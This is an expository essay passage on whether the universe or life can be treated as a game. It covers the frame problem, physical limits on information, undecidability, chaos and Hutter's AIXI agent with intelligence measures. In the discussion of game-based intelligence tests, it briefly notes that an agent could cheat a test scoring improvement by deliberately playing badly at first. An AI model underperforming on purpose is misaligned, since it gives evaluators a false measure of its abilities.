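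Dennett also accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts, saying Dreyfus had once claimed that no computer could play chess. Dreyfus denied this. He said his 1965 remark that no computer could play even amateur chess described the programs of the time, and that he had always accepted that a computer could in principle play at world-champion level.

### A telephone and a drinks can

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a more technical version of the relevance problem. They wanted a program to prove, by logic, that one person could start a conversation with another by telephone. The caller has a telephone and looks up the number. To complete the proof, they had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone does not guarantee this. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need 100,000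 such statements about what does not change. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

Chess avoids the frame problem because its rules specify exactly what each move changes. Shannon's routine for an ordinary move empties one square, fills another, switches the turn and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that a fact persists unless some listed action changes it, which removes most of the need to list what each action leaves unchanged. But someone still has to know what each action changes. For example, a caller still has a telephone after looking up a number, but may not after calling the telephone company to cancel the line.

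The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that a robot should store little description of the world and instead look at the world often, because the world is its own best model. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move around and sense their surroundings than to get from those creatures to reasoning. In his view, researchers who begin with chess have already removed the hard part of the problem.

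His laboratory's robot Herbert collected drinks cans from offices. One part of its control system drove it up to a can, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert kept no record of the can, so it had nothing to correct if someone took the can away.

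This works well for facts that a robot can check by looking, but less well for planning around things it can't see, such as whether a shop will be open tomorrow. Dreyfus liked the approach but objected in 2007 that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks's team had chosen those features, such as cans, just as Shannon had chosen what mattered in chess, such as queens.

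### Rules that people accept and laws that hold anyway

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller account, players pursue a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and they accept those rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but doesn't carry it there by hand.

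The laws of physics are not rules of this kind. Mountaineers may accept a rule against using helicopters because there would be no climb without it, but they don't accept gravity for the sake of the sport. Kasparov could have moved a bishop straight up the board, and the arbiter would have had to stop him, but nobody can break the law of gravity. Isaac King therefore uses "rule" in two senses when he compares physical laws to the rules of chess.

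This does little to weaken the game claim, because in the formal sense a rule is anything that takes one state to the next, and gravity does that. Deep Blue's circuits generated only legal moves, so it could no more break the rules of chess than a climber can break the law of gravity. Suits's definition does more to weaken two assumptions that people easily carry over from chess: that somebody has a complete copy of the rules, and that the rules include a goal.

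### Choosing which game to play

*Games Unlike Life* (Nguyen, 2023) reports an objection from another philosopher, Elijah Millgram, that is mainly about the goal. A chess player can consider whether extra pieces or a better position is the surer way to win, but the game fixes winning as the goal, and it fixes the permitted moves too. In life, people have to decide what to aim for, and they may find that something they wanted for years was worthless. They also negotiate the rules as they go.

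C. Thi Nguyen replies that the goal is fixed only within a game, and that players choose their games. He separates the local goal, such as reaching the top of a climbing wall, from the purpose of playing, such as improving footwork or impressing friends. The purpose can also change, as when someone who came to train discovers that moving gracefully is a pleasure in itself. Nguyen learned from the board game *Galaxy Trucker* that watching his own badly built machine fall apart could be hilarious. People who try many games, and ask each time whether the goal was worth having, are doing a quick version of what Millgram recommends, testing values by living with them for a while.

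Nguyen accepts that no single game can do this. He thinks a game that people can't easily leave does harm, and gives the example of Twitter users who adopt like and follower counts as their own goals.

His reply helps someone who wants to train a learner on many games. It gives less support to the idea that life is one very large game, because his players choose between games from outside them. A defender could treat that choice as a move in a still larger game, but would then have to answer Millgram's question of how the larger game is scored.

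### When the machine learns what is relevant

Dreyfus's objection is strongest against hand-written rules, because the programmer has to decide beforehand what could matter, and everyday life keeps producing exceptions. It is much less clear that the objection works against a system that learns what is relevant from examples, since nobody has to write a rule for each exception.

Writing with his brother Stuart in 1988, Dreyfus treated neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical connections, as a serious alternative to the rule-based programs he had attacked. He accepted that they could acquire a skill without being given its rules, but denied that this would be enough for human-like intelligence. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and a network might learn one that people would find absurd. He argued that to generalise as people do, a network might need a brain-like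 structure, human needs and a human-like body.

Results from game-playing networks partly supported him. Togelius wrote in 2022 that networks trained on one video game often failed on another level of the same game, or even on the same level with slight visual changes. They had learned what worked in training without learning what mattered to the game. Training across many games has since helped.

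Large language models are harder for Dreyfus to explain. They have no human body, yet they often pick out what matters in everyday situations that no programmer described to them. His best reply is probably that they acquired a human sense of relevance from text written by people with bodies and needs. He would then have to give up the claim that a machine needs a body of its own. But the models also create a problem for the method reading, because they learned much of what they know about everyday life by predicting human writing, before any training that resembles playing a game.

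## From the 1960s: what physics says about rules and states

### Watching someone else's game

In a 1961 lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Feynman asked his students to imagine the world as a great chess game played by the gods. Physicists can watch, but nobody tells them the rules. If they watch for long enough, they may work out a few, and Feynman called those rules fundamental physics. Physicists can tell their list is still incomplete because every so often a piece makes a move, such as castling, that they can't explain.

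Watchers can also find a regularity that later fails. Suppose they notice that one bishop is always on a dark square. This follows from the rule that bishops move diagonally, so it holds for as long as that bishop survives. After looking away for a while, they see the bishop on a light square. The other side had captured the first bishop, and a pawn had reached the far edge of the board and become a new one.

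Even a complete list of rules wouldn't explain why a player made a particular move. *The Relation of Physics to Other Sciences*, a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, uses chemistry as the example. Quantum mechanics explains the rules of chemistry in principle, but predicting what will happen in a given reaction is very difficult, so "we may know the rules, but we cannot play very well".

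In Feynman's picture, the gods choose the moves and physicists study only the rules. The physics reading treats the universe itself as a game, so it also depends on whether the universe has a finite number of states and whether its laws are definite enough for a program to follow. Even if both conditions hold, there might be no player who can make much use of the rules.

### How many states a kilogram can have

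In classical physics, even a marble on a ruler has infinitely many states, because its position is a number with endless digits. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that in quantum physics, a region of limited size and energy has only finitely many states that a measurement could tell apart.

His argument came from black holes. A black hole has an entropy, roughly the logarithm of the number of internal states that would look the same from outside, and this entropy is proportional to the area of its surface, or horizon. Suppose someone could pack unlimited entropy into a small, light box and then drop the box into a black hole. The box's entropy would disappear from view, and the horizon would grow too little to make up for it. Total entropy would then fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So Bekenstein concluded that the box's entropy $S$ must have a ceiling:

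$$S \le \frac{2\pi k_B E R}{\hbar c}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of a sphere around the box, $E$ is the energy inside it, $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing by $k_B \ln 2$ turns entropy into bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The energy of a mass $m$ at rest is $mc^2$, so one kilogram within a radius of 0.1 metres can hold at most

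$$I \le \frac{2\pi m c R}{\hbar \ln 2} = \frac{2\pi \times 1 \times (3.00 \times 10^{8}) \times 0.1}{(1.05 \times 10^{-34}) \times 0.693} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{42} \text{ bits}$$

The number of states is 2 raised to that power, which has about $7.8 \times 10^{41}$ digits, whereas the number of legal Go positions has 171. Ordinary matter has far less entropy than the limit allows. A litre of water, which weighs a kilogram and would fit inside the sphere, has an entropy of about $4 \times 10^{26}$ bits at room temperature.

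In 2002, the physicist Seth Lloyd made similar estimates for the observable universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starting with speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a system with average energy $E$ above its minimum needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the old one. A kilogram of matter can therefore make at most about $5 \times 10^{50}$ such changes a second. Lloyd multiplied the rate for all the matter in the observable universe by the universe's age and got about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang.

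For memory, he calculated the largest entropy the same matter could have, which it would reach if it all turned into radiation. That gives about $10^{90}$ bits, or about $10^{120}$ if gravity can also store information.

These figures are rough. Lloyd's two formulas for the number of operations give about $2 \times 10^{119}$ and $3 \times 10^{121}$ with his own inputs. By coincidence, Shannon's estimate for the number of possible chess games is also $10^{120}$. If every operation in the history of the universe had listed one chess game, the list might only now be nearly finished.

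The larger figure for memory comes from the holographic principle, the conjecture that the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold. The limit is about one bit for each square whose side is the Planck length, $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves a distant enough galaxy today will never reach Earth. If the acceleration continues at a constant rate, a horizon of fixed area will surround every observer, and the region inside could hold roughly $10^{122}$ bits. One player could then only ever observe or affect a region with finitely many distinguishable states, even if space is infinite.

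### Two states and a continuum

Quantum mechanics also contains quantities that vary continuously, which seems to conflict with a finite count. The spin of an electron shows how the two fit together. A measurement along the vertical axis finds the spin either up or down. Beforehand, the state is a combination

$$a\,|\text{up}\rangle + b\,|\text{down}\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1$$

The complex numbers $a$ and $b$ are the amplitudes, and $|a|^2$ is the chance of finding the spin up. There are infinitely many choices of $a$ and $b$, but Bekenstein's kind of counting gives the spin just two states, or one bit, because it counts only states that one measurement could tell apart with certainty. Suppose someone prepares an electron with its spin pointing in one of two directions 2 degrees apart, and a friend has to say which. With the best possible measurement, the friend will be right 50.9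 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

This weakens the comparison with a chessboard. The electron's full state must include the amplitudes, because "up" or "down" alone doesn't determine the chances of what happens next. So a limit on distinguishable states doesn't give a finite list of positions like Tromp's for chess. This is a small problem for the physics reading, because formal games can have continuous states. Also, nearly equal amplitudes give nearly equal chances, so a finite list would be enough for any chosen margin of error.

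The length of the list is a bigger problem. One spin needs two amplitudes, two spins need four (for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and every added spin doubles the number. Three hundred spins need about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits for all the matter in the observable universe. Three hundred light switches also have $2^{300}$ possible settings, but 300 entries are enough to record which setting they are in. The general quantum state of 300 spins has a separate amplitude for every combination of up and down.

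A quantum computer avoids this problem by using quantum parts to represent quantum parts. Lloyd points out that it can simulate a system with local interactions using about as many parts as the system has. But its user still can't read out all the amplitudes, because each measurement returns only one of the possible outcomes.

None of this proves that the universe has finitely many states. In 2008, the physicist Horacio Casini proved a version of Bekenstein's bound for quantum fields without gravity. But the count that includes gravity depends on the holographic principle, which has no general proof. Lloyd says that an accurate count of gravitational information requires a full quantum theory of gravity, which physicists still don't have.

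### Zuse's grid and the quantum dice

The German engineer Konrad Zuse, who built one of the first programmable computers, proposed in the late 1960s that the universe might be a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates by a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. In Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and an empty cell comes to life if exactly three are. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram later developed similar ideas about physics, known as digital physics.

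If Zuse was right, the rule book of the universe could fit on a page. But a simple grid doesn't match physics well. A square grid has special directions along its rows and columns, whereas the known laws are the same in every direction. A theorem that John Bell proved in 1964 also implies that if the cells of an automaton of Zuse's kind have definite values and respond only to their neighbours, it can't produce the correlations that experiments find between pairs of separated particles. Bell's theorem doesn't apply if the experimenters' choices of what to measure were never independent of the particles. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has defended an automaton theory on roughly these lines, but most physicists are unwilling to accept that assumption.

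Lloyd's version of digital physics is quantum from the start, so Bell's theorem is not an objection to it. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* summarises his view as treating the states of the particles as the memory and the laws of physics as something like the operating system. Lloyd says the universe mostly computes its own evolution. That makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, since any universe that changed in a regular way would also be computing its own evolution. He regards his numbers as uncontroversial as limits on computers and simulations, but more controversial as a description of a computation that the universe itself performs.

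A player doesn't need the universe to be a computer, only for a computer to be able to work out what the laws imply. The physicist David Deutsch turned this into a physical principle in 1985. As *Hypercomputation* quotes it, a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Perfectly" is weaker than it sounds. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) explains that Deutsch's machine only has to match the system's inputs and outputs, while Feynman wanted a simulation whose inner workings matched nature's as well. The weaker kind is enough for a player, just as a chess program doesn't need to contain anything resembling a wooden bishop. (The theoretical agent AIXI also depends on the assumption that the world is computable.)

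Quantum chance barely weakens the comparison with games, because games can include chance too. Backgammon has dice, and game theorists represent a roll as a chance move, in which the next state is selected according to fixed probabilities. Quantum theory supplies such probabilities through the Born rule, the squaring of amplitudes in the electron example. A program can calculate the odds of each outcome, though it can't predict which way a particular electron will come out, and the formal definition of a game requires only these probabilities.

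It is less clear when chance enters. Between measurements, amplitudes change smoothly and deterministically, but physicists disagree about what happens at a measurement. In some theories, a truly random event picks one outcome. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch, so there is no chance move in the ordinary sense. A player can use the Born rule without settling this, but the claim that the universe has definite rules needs a qualification, because physicists don't agree on how one of the most important ones works.

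### Questions that no program can answer

A rule can be easy to apply and still lead to questions that no general method can answer. Alan Turing found the standard example in 1936. It is now called the halting problem, and it asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could always answer this correctly. Someone could then write a new program that runs this test on itself, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "never stops". The answer would be wrong either way, so no such test can exist. Computer scientists call a type of question undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

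In 1990, the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional landscape of forces can carry out any computation, with the digits of its coordinates serving as memory. Predicting whether the particle will ever enter a certain region can then be equivalent to determining whether a program will stop, so no general method can do it, even given the exact starting point. However, the particle's coordinates need unlimited digits. A small disturbance would scramble the later digits, and if Bekenstein was right, no finite particle could store them all.

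The best-known quantum example concerns the energy needed to raise a material above its lowest energy level. A material is "gapped" if the next level is a definite distance above the lowest, and "gapless" if the levels above the lowest form a continuous range. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no program can always determine whether a material is gapped or gapless from a description of the forces between its neighbouring particles.

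The proof uses a family of square grids of identical particles, one for each whole number $n$, and encodes the digits of $n$ in the forces between the particles. At lowest energy, each grid contains a record of a computer running on the input $n$. A run that stops adds a little energy. The energy added by a single run shrinks toward zero as the run gets more space, so the proof places many copies of the run on a tiling pattern that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. The number of squares big enough for a run to finish grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total energy added. The material is gapped if the program stops on input $n$ and gapless if it doesn't. Anyone who could always tell whether a material is gapped could therefore solve the halting problem.

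The theorem is about grids that grow without limit. For a grid of any fixed size, a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels and compare them. But it can't in general predict from small grids how larger ones will behave, because the program might stop only after more steps than fit on any grid examined so far.

A later result suggests that a small change can remove at least some of this undecidability. In 2020, a group that included Angelo Lucia extended the theorem to a one-dimensional chain of particles. Special markers divide the chain into segments, and each segment gives a tiny energy bonus that shrinks extremely fast as the segment gets longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added a fixed energy penalty to every marker. However small that penalty is, it outweighs the bonus for long enough segments.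 For example, the bonus for a segment of length six is at most $2^{-64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, so a penalty of $10^{-10}$ exceeds it. A computer can then determine whether there is a gap by checking chains only up to a certain length. The proof covers one family of chains and one kind of disturbance, so undecidability may be more robust in other systems.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much larger conclusion, that the universe can't be a simulation. They imagine a finished theory of quantum gravity as a finite set of axioms from which physicists calculate everything else. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system, if it is consistent and can express arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues hold that some of these statements would describe physical facts,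 such as the exact state of a particular black hole. They argue that a complete account of nature would therefore need something beyond calculation, which they call non-algorithmic understanding, and that no simulation could provide it because every simulation runs on an algorithm.

Their argument would also threaten the idea that a program could apply the rules of the universe, but they move too quickly from what a theory can prove to what a system can do. Redden (2025) explains the difference in *Provability vs. Execution* using the Game of Life. No general method can tell whether a pattern in Life will ever settle down, yet a child can work out the next generation by counting neighbours, without answering that question first. Redden describes his paper as a personal research project, but this objection is easy to check and seems right. To rescue the argument, someone would have to find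 a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

Nobody has found a physical process that a computer would get wrong. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), objects that physicists have never measured a provably uncomputable quantity. The known examples, including Moore's particle and the spectral gap, all involve something infinite, such as infinitely many atoms or an infinitely fine grid. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, defends the original paper in the journal that published it, and suggests that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature rather than to human minds. That makes the theory less centred on people, but it doesn't identify a process that a computer would get wrong.

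The opposite view isn't proven either. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has worked out that if a computer program can reproduce every observable physical process, and some other universe can simulate ours, then nothing prevents ours from simulating that universe in return. Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) reports that the work offers no experimental tests. So computable laws are a reasonable working assumption that hasn't been disproved so far. If the assumption failed, the universe could still be a formal game, because the definition requires a definite rule but not one that anyone can calculate.

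### Thirty-three steps

Even if the laws are computable and a player knows all of them, the player still has to measure the present state, and in many systems small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error of $10^{-10}$ doubles at every step, it grows by a factor of $2^{33}$, or about $8.6 \times 10^9$, in 33 steps. The error is then about 0.86, as large as the quantity itself. Measuring ten billion times more precisely would reduce the starting error to $10^{-20}$ but extend the forecast by only about 33 steps, to 66.

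A very simple rule behaves like this. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops any whole part. Repeating it from exactly 1/3 gives 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 and so on forever. A player who records the start as 0.3333333333 and then makes no mistakes will predict about 0.38 for step 33, when the true value is about 0.67. The prediction fails even though the rule involves no chance and the player knows the rule perfectly. Mathematicians call this chaos. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in 1961, when he restarted a computer model of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new forecast gradually lost all resemblance to the old one.

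Chaos is a serious problem for a player who wants to plan everything in advance, but much less so for one who can keep looking. If the player in the doubling example measures again every ten steps, with the same error of $10^{-10}$, the error never grows beyond about $10^{-7}$. People balance a broom on one hand this way, by correcting small leans that would otherwise soon become a fall. This is also a reason to follow Brooks's advice and look at the world frequently. Sensitivity can even help a player who acts as well as looks, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a regular cycle.

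This reply works only where the player can measure and act faster than the errors grow. A ship's captain can steer around a storm in tomorrow's forecast, but can't choose next year's best sailing date by calculating the weather that far ahead.

A player that occupies a small part of the observable universe can't simulate all of it directly. Lloyd's $10^{90}$ bits and $10^{120}$ operations are also the minimum that a quantum computer would need to do this. By his generous estimate, all the computers built by about 2001 had performed about $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations in total. A real player therefore has to use a simplified picture, which may leave out details that matter.

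### A machine that must predict its own lamp

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, also proves a limit on knowledge that does not depend on chaos or the size of computers. The paper treats observation, prediction and memory as forms of inference. An inference device has a set-up, which determines the question, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about what that fact is, some set-up guarantees the right conclusion. The device is part of the universe that the questions are about.

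Every such device has at least one fact that it can't infer. For example, a machine whose lamp turns green for yes and red for no can't correctly answer the question "Will your lamp be red when you answer?" Green would mean that the lamp is red, and red would mean that it isn't, so both answers are wrong. More memory or better measurements wouldn't help, but a second machine could easily answer the question.

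Two machines can't both always predict each other if neither's set-up restricts the other's. Suppose the first machine has to show the same colour as the second, while the second has to show a different colour from the first. If each could always predict the other's colour, both would succeed, and the colours would have to be the same and different at once. This is the children's game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Wolpert also defines a more powerful kind of device, comparable to a computer that can run any other computer's program, and proves that a universe can contain at most one.

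The theorem assumes very little about physics. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the limits would hold even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and even if the devices could compute things that no ordinary computer can.

So no player inside the universe could be the calculator that Laplace imagined in 1814, which would know every position and force and could therefore foresee everything. But the theorem doesn't prevent astronomers from predicting eclipses, and it doesn't imply that the facts out of reach are important. Good play also doesn't require perfect prediction. In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin fairly wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

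### Where the laws leave a blank

Physical laws supply one part of a game, the rules for how one state leads to the next, or to the probabilities of the next. King's comparison of chess moves with particles is fair for that part. But in chess the next position depends on both the present position and the move a player chooses. The fundamental laws of physics use only the present state, with no separate input for a move. The Game of Life also leaves nothing to decide after someone sets up the first pattern, which is why people call it a zero-player game.

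The laws don't contain payoffs either. Physicists can find the path of a thrown ball by calculating a quantity called the action for every conceivable path and picking a path where small changes make almost no difference to it. In simple cases, this is the path with the least action. This condition can't rank one lawful outcome above another, because every motion that obeys the classical laws meets it, whether the ball lands in a basket or breaks a window. Entropy tends to rise, but it doesn't work as a score either, since a score that rewarded rising entropy would rate burning down a library highly.

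Chess ends at checkmate, but the laws of physics don't define any state of the universe as final. Cosmologists expect that the stars will eventually burn out and usable energy will run down. There may be no players left after that, but the laws would still apply to whatever remained.

A defender of the physics reading can add the missing parts. Engineers do this whenever they write an equation for a motor that includes a voltage chosen by a controller. They draw a boundary around the controller and treat whatever crosses it as a free move, although the same laws govern the atoms on both sides. If the resulting player has consistent preferences, the defender can use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to assign the payoffs. But the laws don't determine where the boundary goes, so the same atoms can give different games. If an engineer draws the boundary around a whole robot, a jammed wheel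 is part of the player, but if the boundary surrounds only the robot's control program, the wheel is part of the board.

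## From 2000: one learning agent for every computable game

### An agent that starts with every program

An engineer who describes a motor as a game chooses the boundary and the payoffs, and usually knows how the motor behaves. In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defined an agent, now called AIXI, that has a boundary and a reward signal but doesn't know the rules. It combines decision theory, which finds the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which predicts how a sequence will continue when the probabilities are unknown. AIXI is the strongest formal version of the representation reading because it treats every task that a computer program could set as a game and uses one agent to play them all.

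The agent in the three-cell corridor had to know which cell it was in. AIXI instead uses its whole history of actions, observations and rewards, so it needs no list of states. Two visits to the same room count as different situations because the second comes after a longer history. Keeping the whole history takes a lot of memory, but it includes everything the agent has seen.

AIXI has a list of candidate environments in place of known rules. Each candidate is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One program might play chess against the agent, and another might simulate the corridor with a side door into a yard. Every program is a string of 0s and 1s, so listing strings from shortest to longest eventually includes every program.

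Before the agent has seen anything, a program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* presents this weight as the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. These starting weights are called the universal prior. They favour short programs for the same reason that people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but gives 58 next. Both answers fit the four numbers, so anyone who prefers 10 is relying on simplicity.

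### Two buttons and two programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons and only two candidate programs. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 under both. The right button always gives 0 under the first program, which is 3 bits long, and 1 under the second, which is 5 bits long. (Realistic programs would be much longer.) The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

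If the agent has only one press left, it should press left, which is worth 0.5 against 0.2 for the right button. If it has $n$ presses left, pressing left every time brings $0.5n$. The alternative is to press right once and then stay with whichever button turns out to be better, which brings on average

$$0.8 \times 0.5(n-1) + 0.2 \times n = 0.6n - 0.4$$

This is larger than $0.5n$ when $n$ is more than 4. With five presses left, the agent expects 2.6 from trying the right button and 2.5 from ignoring it, so it tries the right button. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the calculation already includes how it could use what it learns.

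If the right button gives a reward of 1, the shorter program predicted wrongly and its weight drops to zero. The longer program now has all the remaining weight, although it started out only a quarter as likely, and the agent presses right from then on. If the right button gives no reward, the agent drops the longer program and goes back to the left button. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) also describes AIXI's learning as eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with the history.

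The full equation does this for every program at once:

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the present step, $m$ is the last step whose reward counts, $a$ is an action, and $e$ is an observation together with its reward $r$. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $q$ is a program.

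The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that fit both the history so far and one particular future. The bracket is the total reward in that future. The remaining terms work back to the present. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. Shannon's chess program alternated between the highest and the lowest score because Black wants White to lose. AIXI replaces the lowest score with an average because most environments aren't opponents. If the environment contains a computable opponent, some of the programs describe it.

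### Which objections AIXI escapes

AIXI doesn't need to know the rules or have a finite set of states. The cook in Savage's omelette example left no probability for a hard-boiled egg. AIXI doesn't rule out any computable possibility this way, because it gives every program some weight from the start.

But AIXI considers every possible future before taking its first action, which is the kind of planning Savage called preposterous. It can do this only because the theory assumes unlimited computation.

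It makes other assumptions too. The environment must be computable, although it may include chance as long as a program can calculate the odds. Legg and Hutter defend this by saying there is no evidence that a computer couldn't simulate the physical universe, which is roughly the conclusion from the physics discussed earlier. The agent also needs fixed channels, with finite sets of possible actions and observations. And it does its calculations outside the environment, so nothing that happens there can interrupt them.

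The reward arrives through one of these channels as a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal because it works for agents that can't follow instructions in words, just as treats work for training a dog. The dog's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broader sense its goal is flexible, because the trainer can reward any trick. This flexibility makes AIXI useful for almost any purpose, but it doesn't answer Hutton's question about what counts as winning in life, because somebody or something outside the agent still has to decide what to reward.

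### A measure of intelligence

In 2007, Legg and Hutter used the same weights to measure the intelligence of any agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1.

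A small version of the measure uses only the two button programs and takes the average reward over ten presses as the value. An agent that always presses left scores $0.5/8 + 0.5/32$, or about 0.078. An agent that always presses right scores 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer, for a total of about 0.031. An agent that tries the right button once and then keeps to the better one averages 0.45 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer, for a total of about 0.088, the highest of the three. In the full measure, AIXI gets the top score by definition.

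Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of how well each action was rewarded after each observation, takes the best action 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise acts at random. This agent would lose to Deep Blue at chess but score higher overall, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It still fails in some very easy environments, such as one that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because its table doesn't record the previous action.

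The measure rewards sensible expectations more than success on a particular occasion. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, so an intelligent player soon says "Yes" every time. But anyone who says "Yes" in the 13th round gets shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but environments like this have little weight in the measure because they are complicated.

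It is less clear that the measure captures what people usually mean by general intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit they don't know how well a human would do. Much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. A defender can reply that the measure is meant for all possible agents, but then a high score wouldn't necessarily mean that an agent could run a hospital.

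### Drawing games out of a hat

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed estimating it by testing agents on a random sample of games. The paper defines a game broadly, as a system of rules in which an agent that knows all or part of the state can influence outcomes of different value.

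The games would come from a game description language, a notation in which a short text specifies a complete game. A computer would draw texts at random, with shorter ones more likely, and let the agent play each game without reading its rules. Each game's weight is already built into its chance of being drawn, so the agent's overall score is a plain average of its scores on the games. This estimate gets more accurate as the agent plays more games, and the testers can stop at any time.

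Schaul and colleagues also counted time, which Legg and Hutter had deliberately left out. They measure the complexity of a game by

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

where $l(\mu)$ is the length of its description and $\tau(\mu)$ is how long a computer takes to run it. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time lowers a game's weight as much as adding one bit to its description.

The agent has limited time for each game and decides how to divide it between practice and a scored test. Once it starts the test, it can't go back to practising. This lets a slow learner and a program that only reasons be scored on the same scale. An agent could easily cheat a test that scored improvement directly by playing badly on purpose at first.

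Schaul and colleagues respond to the objection that most random games would be pointless. They argue that every agent will fail at the impossible games and any reasonable agent will master the trivial ones, so only the interesting games will affect the ranking. That seems right, though finding enough interesting games may take a very large sample.

The choice of language is a harder problem. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language of Stanford University's General Game Playing Competition but six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games, so the game would have a very different weight in tests based on the two languages. Schaul and colleagues accept that a test using a specialised language measures a narrow set of skills, and suggest building a 3D game engine into the interpreter so that the test can include moving and seeing.

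Their proposal is a good way to test whether a learner can handle unfamiliar games, but it can't show by itself that the skill carries over to anything else, which the method reading requires. Schaul and colleagues remark that researchers once expected serious progress in chess to produce techniques for real-world problems, and that it didn't.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

AIXI has to run each candidate program to check whether it fits the history, but because of the halting problem, there is no general way to determine whether a slow program will ever produce an output. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI isn't computable.

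Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, offered a limited version of the agent that does at least as well as any other agent with time $t$ and space $l$. Its computation time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $t$ is 16 steps and $l$ is only 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of ordinary text, this is about $2 \times 10^{31}$ steps, as many as Lloyd estimated for all the computers built by about 2001.

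Much rougher versions do run. Schaul and colleagues report that in 2009 a group including Joel Veness built one that estimates the averages by random sampling. The same program learned to play simple mazes, noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man reasonably well. These results slightly support the method reading, but the tasks were tiny.

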